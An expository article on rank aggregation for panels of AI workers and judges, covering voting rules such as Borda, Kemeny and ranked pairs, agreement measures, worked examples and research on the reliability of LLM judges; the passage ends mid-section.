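# Rank aggregation for consensus among independent AI workers and judges

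## How workers, judges and a counting rule produce one result

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one ranking or one winner. Elections with numbered ballots use it, as do juries that award prizes by points. When it is applied to AI systems, the items are answers. Several systems attempt the same task, several judges rank the answers, and a fixed rule combines those rankings into one result. A worker is a system that produces an answer, called an output, without seeing the other answers. A judge is an AI system or a person who ranks the outputs, and a worker may also serve as a judge. One judge's ranking is a ballot, and the judges whose ballots are counted together form a panel. With a panel, users don't have to find one judge good enough to trust alone, but this raises the question of when agreement among the judges is good evidence that the winning output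 is right.

The oldest of these rules predate computers by centuries. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, presented his points system to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the late eighteenth century, about 350 years after Nicholas of Cusa described the same idea. The Marquis de Condorcet objected that Borda's count let irrelevant candidates affect the result, and he treated an election as a way to pool uncertain estimates of who was best. The statistician Maurice Kendall published a measure of how similar two rankings are in 1938, and he and Bernard Babington Smith published one for a whole panel in 1939. John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, returns the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots.

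### From a task to a count

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, ran a simple version of the procedure with six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question on its own. The researchers then removed the names, shuffled the answers and showed them to every model. Each model ranked all six, including its own. A voting rule merged the six rankings into one for that question.

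Workers answer separately so that one worker's mistake doesn't spread to the rest before anyone has judged it. Hiding the names and shuffling the order are meant to counter AI judges' tendency to favour their own outputs, longer outputs and outputs in certain positions. Hiding the names only partly prevents judges from favouring their own outputs, since a model may still prefer its own style of answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), an experiment on teams of AI agents, therefore also keeps workers and judges separate.

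The operator also has to publish the counting rule before the ballots arrive, because an operator who chose the rule after reading the ballots could sometimes choose the winner. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where language models assess one another, changing the rule altered some of the ranks.

If the rule and the ballots are both public, anyone can repeat the count, but not every system with a panel allows this. LLM Council, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, sends a question to several models and asks them to rank each other's work. A "Chairman" model then produces the final response, according to Karpathy's description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*. VentureBeat reports that the models see anonymised answers and that the chairman receives the original question, the answers and the rankings. The rankings are therefore only advice to the chairman, and outsiders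 cannot recompute its response.

### What a recount leaves to trust

Election researchers have long studied recounts. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end verifiability*, start with the crudest scheme that works, which is to post every voter's name and vote on a public board. Voters can check their own entries, and anyone can add up the votes without trusting an official, but no vote is secret. An AI judge may need secrecy less than a citizen does, but a public ballot still lets outsiders reward or punish whoever controls the judge.

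The board must also be trustworthy. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists four requirements: anyone can read the board, nobody can remove or change an entry, all readers see the same contents, and the board stays available until checking is over. Security definitions in that field typically assume all four. Without them, whoever collects the ballots can drop an unwelcome one before publication. Voters might notice, but an AI judge will check for its ballot only if someone has built it to do so. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a verifiable election yields no meaningful evidence if nobody verifies it.

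A recount also doesn't check how the judges were chosen, and that choice can settle the result before anyone votes. One party may control several accounts, or the judges may be so alike that five ballots hold little more information than one. In *Agents-as-Peers*, the same agents set the tasks, compete and judge, so almost everything depends on who is in the group. A judge identified only by its model name may also change or become unavailable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark student essays and found that moving from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered the marks by 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. Another of the twelve became unavailable halfway through the study because its provider had retired it to "legacy" status.

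The result also depends on which outputs each judge sees. If every judge ranks every output, the operator controls only the order of presentation. With hundreds of outputs, each judge sees only a handful, and an output compared only with weak ones wins easily. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show that the error in the estimated qualities depends on which pairs the judges compare. If the outputs fall into two groups and no judge compares outputs across them, further judging within each group cannot show how the two groups compare.

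The judges' written instructions may matter most. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, kept the outputs fixed (reports on weaknesses in a simulated computer network) and varied the checklist that the judge applied. Hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports. Model-generated checks passed 2 to 8%, nearly always because they required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge model moved these rates by a few percentage points. The judges gave pass or fail verdicts, so the experiment does not show how much instructions change a ranking. But when all the judges on a panel use the same instructions, adding more judges will not average out a fault in those instructions.

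AI judges can also ignore their instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did when the answers came from the Gemma model, and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA. Some of the failures may be due to the reversed criteria themselves, which another model wrote and the researchers checked by hand only qualitatively. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders see what the operator asked for, but neither the instructions nor the count shows whether the judges followed them.

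### Why judges rank instead of scoring

Scores contain more information than rankings, since anyone can turn scores into a ranking but nobody can recover scores from a ranking. Their drawback is that judges use scales differently. In Sunkavalli's study, the average marks of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on the same 977 Brazilian exam essays, although all twelve judges correlated about equally well with the human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one model may use all five values of a five-point scale while another, given the same instructions, uses only three. Scores also bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judge models gave averages between 7 and 8 even to the response marked as the worse of a pair, and frequent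 ties hid the differences between responses.

A judge who marks every output down by the same amount does no harm if every judge scores every output, because all the averages fall equally. Harm arises when judges see different outputs or spread their marks differently. Suppose two judges give output A a 7 and output B a 6, while a third gives A a 2 and B a 9. B then averages 7 and A averages 5.3, so one judge has overruled two. Rankings prevent this because each ballot records only which output is ahead, and A is ahead on two of the three.

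In the same example, the dissenting judge may have found a fatal error in A and been right to score it 2, but a ranking can't record how severe the error was. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the outputs is good. Judges who rank three wrong answers still produce a winner, so someone has to check separately whether the winner is acceptable.

Another argument for comparison applies to human judges. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site, each with 100 people, who either gave numbers or said which of two items was larger or better. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time and people who gave numbers 46%; for the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Direct comparison produced less error and took less time in all seven tasks,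 though the gap in error was only two percentage points for rating advertising taglines, where the researchers counted disagreement because there was no true answer. A single comparison still carries less information than a number, so according to the paper's mathematical analysis, comparison is better only where its noise is low enough to make up for that.

This may not carry over to AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distractor features to answers, meaning traits that a judge likes but that do not make an answer better. Preferences between two answers flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A ranking of six outputs may behave differently from the pairs they tested, but the result suggests that rankings can fix the calibration problem and still leave judges easier to distract.

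### Five ballots, counted and compared

Suppose five judges rank three outputs, A, B and C. Three judges rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

The Borda count gives an output one point for every output ranked below it on each ballot, then adds up its points across all ballots. With three outputs, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| Output | Points from the three A, B, C ballots | Points from the two B, C, A ballots | Borda total |
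|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins by one point, and the combined ranking is B, A, C. However, three of the five judges prefer A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner and some other rules would choose it. B wins here because no judge ranks it last. The count assumes that every step down a ballot is equally large. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which applies Borda points to the rankings of AI judges, lists this assumption among the method's limitations.

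The example also shows what "no single judge has to be trusted" means. A judge who reverses a ballot, from A first and B last to B first and A last, moves the gap between the two by four points, the most any one judge can move it. That is enough to reverse their order when the margin is one point, but not when there are fifty judges and the margin is thirty.

How much do these judges agree? The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. The ballots A, B, C and B, C, A disagree about A and B and about A and C, and agree about B and C, so their distance is 2 out of a possible 3. Kendall's tau rescales the distance $d$ to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With $n$ outputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

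$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{n(n-1)/2} = 1 - \frac{4}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}.$$

Five judges form ten pairs. In four pairs the ballots are identical and tau is 1; in the other six, tau is −1/3. The mean tau is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2.

Kendall's W describes the whole panel with one number between 0 and 1. Add up the places each output received: A has three firsts and two thirds, which makes 9, while B has 8 and C has 13. The average is 10. The squared differences from it are 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 14. Had all five judges agreed, the sums would have been 5, 10 and 15 and the squared differences would have come to 50, the largest possible total. W is the ratio, 14/50 = 0.28. (For $m$ judges and squared differences summing to $S$, the general formula without ties is $W = 12S/(m^2(n^3-n))$.)

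The panel consists of two blocs, each in perfect agreement with itself, but both 0.2 and 0.28 suggest loose, general disagreement. It therefore helps to look at the ballots as well as the coefficient.

### Agreement and correctness

Researchers use Kendall's tau both to compare judges with one another, as in the calculation above, and to compare the combined ranking with a reference, an outside ranking that stands in for the truth. The two figures are easy to confuse. If the reference is A, B, C, then the Borda result B, A, C has one pair out of order and a tau of 1/3. If the reference is C, A, B, every pair is out of order and tau is −1. The judges' agreement with one another is 0.2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the reference.

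Gao and colleagues use tau to compare the panel's ranking with a reference ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. A high tau means that the panel's ranking closely matches those voters' preferences, which may differ from what is correct.

Agreement alone is an even weaker guarantee that a result is correct. Five judges who all make the same mistake produce a W of exactly 1. One judge's repeated marks can also be consistent but wrong. Sunkavalli found that one or two readings of an essay were enough to get a stable mark from every model, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's error was larger than the difference between two trained human markers.

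Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured what happens when the popular answer is wrong. Their agents answered 2,450 medical questions and then reviewed each other's answers. When the most common first answer was wrong but a minority gave a correct one, a committee of agents with open discussion reported the popular wrong answer 73% of the time. Pooling the arguments anonymously reduced that to 60%. These agents could read each other's work, so the result is little evidence about judges who vote separately. In a further test, which isolated the judging, one model ranked the reasoning behind several answers without seeing the answers. On the questions where correct answers were rarest, it ranked the reasoning for a correct answer above that for a wrong one less than half the time. Judging remained poor on such questions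 even when every set held exactly two correct answers and six wrong ones, which suggests that questions hard for workers are also hard for judges.

Across the full range of questions, the judge's rankings still improved accuracy. On identical sets of answers, the most frequent answer was right 63.8% of the time, and combining frequency with the judge's ranking raised that to about 71%.

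## What different rules do with the same ballots

In the five-ballot example, where three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the Borda count elects B even though A is the Condorcet winner. Both facts follow from a table of how many judges rank each output above each of the others. The results below concern only the counting rules and assume that every judge ranks honestly.

| | Above A | Above B | Above C | Row sum |
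|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The row sums are the Borda totals, since each point an output earns on a ballot is one vote for it over a rival. Condorcet's test looks at each cell separately, and A passes because it has more than half of the five votes in both of its cells. B loses to A by one vote and beats C by five, and in the Borda count the large win makes up for the narrow loss.

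The Kemeny rule uses the same cells to find the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the ballots. Each pair in a ranking adds the number of judges who order it the other way. The ranking A, B, C has a total distance of 4, because two judges put B above A, two put C above A, and none put C above B.

| Ranking | Disagreements on A and B | On A and C | On B and C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
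| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny therefore returns A, B, C, and the Borda ranking has the second-lowest cost. Kemeny always puts a Condorcet winner first. If the Condorcet winner were lower down, swapping it with the output directly above would change the order of only that pair. A majority of judges prefers the new order, so the swap would lower the cost, and repeating it would bring the Condorcet winner to the top.

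Two other rules also elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Copeland's rule ranks outputs by the number of rivals they beat in majority votes. Ranked pairs sorts the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each in turn, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. On these ballots, both produce the ranking A, B, C.

According to Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), Kemeny proposed minimising either the sum of the distances or the sum of their squares, and left the choice open. The choice changes the result here because squaring penalises a ranking more heavily for being far from any one ballot. With squared distances, B, A, C scores 5 because it is one step from all five ballots, while A, B, C scores 8 because it is two steps from two of them, so the squared version agrees with Borda. Young and Levenglick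 prefer the unsquared version because it elects Condorcet winners, and that version now carries Kemeny's name.

### Disqualifying an output after the vote

Suppose the operator finds after the judges vote that C's worker broke the rules, and strikes C from every ballot. C was never a serious contender, since all five judges ranked it below B. But removing C takes five Borda points from B and only three from A, so the winner changes from B to A, with 3 points to B's 2.

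A rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its order for any two outputs depends only on how the judges order those two. Borda fails this condition, as this example shows. In work published in 1950 and 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more outputs, no rule can satisfy both independence and three other basic conditions. Maskin (2024) sets out all four in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The other three are that the rule returns a ranking for any possible set of ballots, that it puts one output above another whenever every judge does, and that no single judge dictates the result whatever the others think. Nearly every rule in use meets these three, so it fails independence.

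A short argument shows the conflict for three judges, if the rule also treats all judges alike and all outputs alike. Let the ballots be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two judges put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Under independence, the rule has to treat these three 2–1 votes alike. It can't follow the majority each time, since that would put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. Following the minority each time gives the same cycle in reverse. So a 2–1 vote has to produce a tie. Now let two judges rank A, B, C and one rank B, C, A. A ties with B and A ties with C, both on 2–1 votes, so B and C must tie as well. But all three judges put B above C. Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it replaces the equal treatment of judges and outputs with the much weaker condition that no judge is a dictator.

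Kemeny fails independence too, but it satisfies a weaker version that covers many disqualifications. Removing the output in last place doesn't change the order of the rest. Kemeny chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, and the disagreements that involve the last-placed output are the same however the others are ordered above it. If another order of the others had fewer disagreements, Kemeny would already have chosen it. The same holds for the output in first place, so when the operator disqualifies a Kemeny winner, the runner-up takes over. Young shows in *Optimal Group Decisions* that a slight weakening of Arrow's condition characterises Condorcet's ranking method, which coincides with Kemeny's. This all assumes that the judges would have ordered A and B the same way if they had never seen C. AI judges may not, and a counting rule can't correct for that.

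Maskin thinks that independence is too strict a requirement, and that Borda is right to take C into account. Two of the five judges put C between B and A, which is some evidence that they see a wide gap between B and A. For any three levels of quality, the gap between B and A is widest when C has the middle level, because B and A then have the highest and lowest. Under Borda, the two judges who put B two places above A give B a 4-point advantage, and the three who put A one place above B give A a 3-point advantage, so B wins by one point.

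Maskin therefore proposes that the order of two outputs may also depend on how many others each judge places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this requirement along with some mild conditions that almost all rules satisfy. The argument about gaps assumes that an observer has no reason beforehand to expect any output to behave differently from the others. This is reasonable for outputs from unrelated workers, but it fails if C is a slightly worse copy of B, because every judge then ranks C next to B, whatever they think of A.

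### Majorities that form a cycle

The three ballots used in the argument above (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B) form a Condorcet cycle. Each ballot is a consistent ranking, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Every output gets 3 Borda points and one win under Copeland's rule. Under Kemeny, the three rankings that match a ballot each have 4 pairwise disagreements with the ballots and the other three each have 5, so three rankings tie for best, each with a different winner. Any result that an operator announces from these ballots comes from the tie-break, so the operator needs to publish the tie-break in advance along with the rule.

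Most cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose thirteen judges vote: four rank A, B, C, five rank B, C, A, and four rank C, A, B. A beats B by 8 to 5, B beats C by 9 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 4. Any ranking has to overrule at least one of these majorities, and the 8–5 majority is the smallest. Kemeny returns B, C, A, which has 16 pairwise disagreements with the ballots, against 18 for the next best ranking. Ranked pairs accepts the two 9–4 majorities, skips the 8–5 one and produces the same ranking. Borda also gives this ranking, with totals of 14, 13 and 12. Copeland's rule leaves all three tied.

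Eight of thirteen judges preferred A to B, yet three of the four rules put B first and A last. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) shows that, with $n$ outputs, if more than a share $1 - 1/n$ of the judges prefer one output to another, every Kemeny ranking puts the preferred output higher. Smaller majorities have no such guarantee. When $n$ is even, Kemeny can overrule a majority of $1 - 2/n$. With ten outputs, for example, Kemeny can put Y above X even when 80% of judges prefer X to Y.

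The threshold of $1 - 1/n$ works for Borda too. Each judge who prefers X puts X at least one point ahead of Y, and each judge who prefers Y puts Y at most $n - 1$ points ahead of X. X must therefore finish higher if its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than $n - 1$ to 1, which means a share above $1 - 1/n$. Above that threshold, the choice between Borda and Kemeny can't affect the order of the pair. But the threshold is high. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, six models ranked six answers, so only a unanimous preference would pass it. The threshold is set by the worst case, and on most sets of ballots far smaller majorities will prevail under both rules.

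### Near-identical outputs

Workers that run on the same model may well submit nearly the same answer. Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes the chance of winning for any candidate outside the group.

B and C in the five-ballot example are clones, since every judge ranks C directly below B. Under Borda, A beats B when C is absent but loses when this slightly worse copy of B is added. More copies can overturn far larger majorities. If nine of ten judges prefer A to B, adding nine copies that every judge ranks just below B gives B 91 points and A 90, even though no judge has changed their mind about A and B. The effect is the same whether somebody planned the copies or several workers happened to produce them.

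Adding copies of a rival, however many, cannot defeat a Condorcet winner under Kemeny, Copeland or ranked pairs, because the winner beats each copy by the same vote as it beat the original. The three rules differ only when there is a cycle or a tied vote. In the next example, the same thirteen judges also rank one copy of B, and each places it directly below B.

| Rule | Winner before the copy | Winner after the copy |
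|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B |
| Kemeny | B | A |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | A and B tie |
| Ranked pairs | B | B |

Under Kemeny, copying B hurts B. Ranking B first now means overruling the judges' 8–5 preference for A twice, once for each version of B. That brings the total number of disagreements with the ballots to 28, compared with 27 for a ranking with A first. Under Copeland, the copy gives A and B an extra win each, so C can no longer win, even though it wasn't copied. Ranked pairs accepts or skips majorities in order of size, so repeating one of them doesn't change the result.

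| Condition | Borda | Kemeny | Copeland | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No |
| Removing the last-placed output leaves the rest in order | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |

Ranked pairs does best on these four conditions, which makes it a natural choice where near-duplicates are likely. An operator can also merge near-identical outputs before anyone judges them. This is easy when the answers are single numbers, but for essays someone has to decide how similar two must be to merge them.

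### What singles out Borda and Kemeny

A table of the conditions each rule passes or fails includes only those its compiler thought of. A characterisation theorem describes a rule more completely by proving that it is the only rule that meets all of a short list of conditions.

Peyton Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, which Terzopoulou and Endriss restate in *The Borda class* (2021). Neutrality means that the names of the outputs don't affect the result. Consistency, which they call reinforcement, means that if two separate panels choose the same winner, the combined panel must choose it too. Faithfulness means that with a single judge, that judge's favourite wins. Cancellation means that if every pair of outputs is tied in votes, the whole result is a tie. Young's theorem is about winners, and *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) credits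 Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) with the version for complete rankings.

These conditions lead to Borda. Maskin cites another result of Young's, from 1975, that a consistent rule that treats all judges alike and all outputs alike must be a scoring rule, which gives fixed points for each place on a ballot and adds them up. To find the points, suppose one judge ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Every pair is tied 1–1, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each receive the points for one first place and one last place, while B receives the points for two second places. The totals are equal only if second place is worth halfway between first and last. That gives Borda's even steps, and faithfulness ensures that first place is worth more than last.

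Uneven point gaps between ranks wouldn't fix Borda's main defect. They would make A win the five-ballot example if second place were worth less than a third of first place, but Young and Levenglick prove that with three or more outputs, every scoring rule sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner.

They also prove the more general result that always electing a Condorcet winner is incompatible with consistency in the choice of winners, which requires that if two panels choose the same winner separately, they also choose it when their ballots are combined. For example, Kemeny and ranked pairs both elect B from the thirteen judges' ballots. Suppose that in a second panel of seven judges, four rank B, A, C and three rank A, B, C, so B is the Condorcet winner there. When the panels are combined, A beats both B and C by 11 to 9, so A is the Condorcet winner among the twenty judges even though each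 panel chose B.

Kemeny is consistent about whole rankings, though. If one ranking has the least total disagreement with the ballots in each of two panels, it also has the least in the combined panel, because the totals add up. In the example, the two panels agreed on the winner but not on the ranking, since the first returned B, C, A and the second returned B, A, C. Young and Levenglick's main theorem is that Kemeny is the only rule that is neutral, consistent about rankings and Condorcet. By "Condorcet" they mean that no output appears directly below one that it beats by majority, and that if two adjacent outputs tie in the vote between them, the result also includes the ranking with those two swapped.

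The choice between Borda and Kemeny might matter to an operator who counts ballots in batches or merges panels from different institutions. If all the batches have the same Borda winner, that candidate also wins when they are merged. Under Kemeny, merging can change a winner the batches agree on, unless they also agree on the full order.

Under Kemeny, an honest judge who ranks X above Y could also change the winner from X to Y by joining the panel. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that with at least four outputs and at least four voters, any rule that always selects a Kemeny winner will sometimes give a voter a better result for not voting. Under Borda, the new ballot can't change the winner from X to Y, because it gives X more points than Y.

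Borda can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but it never puts one last. With $m$ judges and $n$ outputs, the average Borda total is $m(n-1)/2$. A Condorcet winner gets more than $m/2$ votes against each of its $n - 1$ rivals, so its total is above average. In the five-ballot example, the average is 5 and A has 6. Counting only first places can put a Condorcet winner last. If two judges rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A and one ranks B, A, C, then B beats both rivals by 3 to 2 but has the fewest first places.

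Borda and Kemeny can choose different winners, but *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) reports a related bound on how far they can diverge. Borda always ranks Kemeny's first-place output above Kemeny's last-place output, and Kemeny always ranks Borda's first-place output above Borda's last-place output.

Duncan Black proposed a compromise that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda. Young and Levenglick call this somewhat ad hoc, since it doesn't start from any principle that a good rule should satisfy. The rule is still easy to explain and recount for a small panel.

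*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, by Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, describes a procedure that uses the ballots to select an aggregation rule. The procedure splits the panel at random into two parts, applies each candidate rule to both parts and measures the Kendall tau distance between the two results. It repeats this over many splits and selects the rule with the smallest average distance. If all the candidate rules elect Condorcet winners, so does the procedure. It can also ignore noise in the ballots. When a large enough panel agrees on first place but fills the remaining places at random, the procedure selects a rule that counts only first places.

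A rule that gives the same result for both halves of a panel is stable, but both halves may share the same error. The procedure uses ballots to select the rule, which seems to conflict with announcing the rule before the ballots arrive. An operator can avoid this conflict by announcing the procedure and the candidate rules in advance, or by running the procedure once and keeping the selected rule for later rounds, which Berker and colleagues suggest as a defence against manipulation.

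### How much work an exact count takes

The Borda count needs one addition for each place on each ballot, and anyone can check it with a spreadsheet. Copeland and ranked pairs need only the table of pairwise votes and a sort. Kemeny is harder to compute, because the obvious method is to count how many pairwise disagreements every possible ranking has with the ballots. Six outputs can be ranked in 720 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

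*Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) credits Bartholdi and colleagues (1989) with the proof that the problem is NP-hard. This means no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every set of ballots as the number of outputs grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard even with a panel of only four judges.

A program can check every possible ranking of a handful of outputs. For twenty, it can instead start with small groups of outputs and find the order of each that disagrees least with the ballots. It then uses those results to order larger groups, trying each member in last place. Twenty outputs form only about a million groups, which an ordinary computer can handle. Exact solvers have ranked as many as 40 candidates within seconds, although some randomly generated elections with 40 candidates and only five voters were too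 hard for a desktop computer in 2006.

The difficulty comes from cycles. If the majorities contain no cycle and no ties, the Kemeny ranking is the order they give, and a simple sort finds it. With an odd number of judges, some kinds of ballots never produce a cycle. This is the case, for example, when the outputs lie on a line from brief to detailed, and each judge has an ideal length and likes outputs less the further they are from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of such patterns, shows that finding the Kemeny winner is then easy, and remains easy for some looser patterns in which the outputs lie on a branching tree. Judges who weigh accuracy, clarity and length differently may not fit any of these patterns.

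When there are too many outputs to find the Kemeny ranking exactly, an operator can use an approximation. *Rank Aggregation* (2015) cites a proof by Coppersmith and colleagues that the Borda ranking has at most five times as many pairwise disagreements with the ballots as the Kemeny ranking, and it proves a factor of 11 for Copeland. In the five-ballot example, Borda has 5 disagreements and Kemeny has 4. The Borda guarantee is of little use when judges disagree. In this example it allows up to 20 disagreements, but even the worst of the six possible rankings has only 11. The guarantee is more useful when the ballots are close together. If all the judges submit the same ranking, the Kemeny ranking has no disagreements, so Borda must match it exactly.

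Other methods come with better guarantees. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* lists one whose cost is at most 8/5 times the lowest possible, a randomised one with a factor of 11/7, and a scheme that gets as close as the user likes given more computing time. But a ranking with close to the lowest cost can still put the wrong output first. For example, B, A, C has a cost only one higher than A, B, C, but it puts B first instead of A.

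### Ballots that rank only some outputs

A judge may leave an output off the ballot because it is worse than the ones listed, or because the judge never saw it. The two cases need different treatment, but a ballot does not show which applies, so the operator has to record which outputs each judge received.

Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three ways of extending the Borda count to judges who list only their favourites, where leaving an output out means ranking it below the listed ones. The pessimistic version gives every unlisted output zero points. The optimistic version gives each the points for the place just below the last listed output. The averaged version gives each the mean of the points for the empty places. Suppose the three judges who prefer A in the five-ballot example list only A, while the other two still rank B, C, A.

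| Version | Points for each unlisted output | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Averaged | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A |
| Optimistic | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | B |

The judges' opinions of A are the same in every row, so the winner depends on how the rule treats the blanks. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that, among Borda-style rules for such ballots, Young's cancellation condition singles out the averaged version, which is a good reason to make it the default. Rules based on pairwise votes avoid the problem here. A beats B and C by 3 to 2, B beats C by 2 to 0 with the other three judges giving no preference, and Kemeny returns the ranking A, B, C.

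Outputs that a judge never saw are harder to deal with, because all three versions reward or punish an output for being absent. In an earlier paper, Terzopoulou and Endriss defined another version, which gives unlisted outputs the same points as the lowest one listed, and they consider it better suited to this case. But under that rule an output can gain from being seen and can never lose, so outputs the operator sends to more judges have an advantage.

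Adding up points only from the judges who saw an output has the same fault. Suppose each judge ranks three outputs, giving 2 points for first place and 1 for second. An output that comes first on all three of its ballots gets 6 points, while one that comes second on all seven of its ballots gets 7. Averaging the points per ballot corrects this, but an output's average still depends on how strong the other outputs on its ballots were.

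Kemeny can count disagreements over only the pairs that a judge ordered, which avoids inventing opinions about the others. Each pair's weight is the difference between the votes on its two sides, so a 2–0 vote and a 20–18 vote carry the same weight. If an operator sends some pairs to more judges than others, those pairs can build up larger differences and have more influence on the ranking.

A pair that nobody compared has no influence. Suppose two judges see only A and B and both prefer A, and two others see only C and D and both prefer C. Six rankings of the four outputs fit every ballot perfectly, three with A first and three with C first.

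## When the combined ranking is likely to be the true one

Suppose the outputs have a true order, an assumption that was not needed to compare the counting rules, and every judge tries to report that order but makes mistakes. Which order is most likely to be true, given the ballots, then depends on how often the judges make mistakes and whether they make them independently.

### The jury theorem

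Condorcet's jury theorem, from the late eighteenth century, is the central result for the case of only two outputs. It assumes that every judge picks the better output with the same probability $p > 1/2$, and that the judges are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't change the odds of another's. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the panel grows. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) states the theorem for judges of different skill, who must all beat chance by at least some fixed margin.

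Take five judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time and the judges err independently, the majority of five judges is right about 68% of the time. With 25 judges this rises to 85%, and with 101 to 98%. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, no better than a single judge. A later section covers how much the mistakes of real AI judges overlap.

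### Ballots as noisy copies of the true order

A ballot on three or more outputs can be partly right, so a model has to give a probability to every possible ranking. The usual one is the Mallows model, published in 1957, which goes back to an idea of Condorcet's. A judge compares every pair of outputs and orders each pair correctly with probability $p$. If the answers form a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again. Let $r = p/(1-p)$ be the odds of ordering a pair correctly. Each pair in the wrong order divides the probability of a ballot by $r$, so

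$$\Pr(\text{ballot} \mid \text{true order}) = \frac{r^{-d}}{Z},$$

where $d$ is the Kendall tau distance between the ballot and the true order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the true order is A, B, C and $p$ is 60%, then $r$ is 1.5. A judge submits the correct ranking 28% of the time. The two rankings with one pair wrong have a probability of 19% each, the two with two pairs wrong have 13% each, and the reversed ranking has 8%. The judge puts A above C 66% of the time but A above B only 60%, because discarding cycles makes it slightly easier to distinguish outputs that are far apart in the true order.

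The probability of a whole set of independent ballots is the product of their separate probabilities. With $m$ judges, and $d_i$ for the distance between judge $i$'s ballot and a supposed true order, the product is

$$\frac{r^{-d_1}}{Z} \times \cdots \times \frac{r^{-d_m}}{Z} = \frac{r^{-(d_1 + \cdots + d_m)}}{Z^m}.$$

$Z$ is the same whichever order is true, and $r$ is above 1, so the product is largest for the order with the smallest total distance to the ballots. That order is the Kemeny ranking. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this method of finding the most likely ranking. The operator doesn't need to know $p$ to use the method, as long as $p$ is above 1/2 and the same for all judges.

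### The most likely winner can differ from the top of the most likely ranking

Young showed that an output which beats every other by majority isn't always the one most likely to be best, although Condorcet had also argued that it is. The five ballots from the earlier sections (three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A) are an example.

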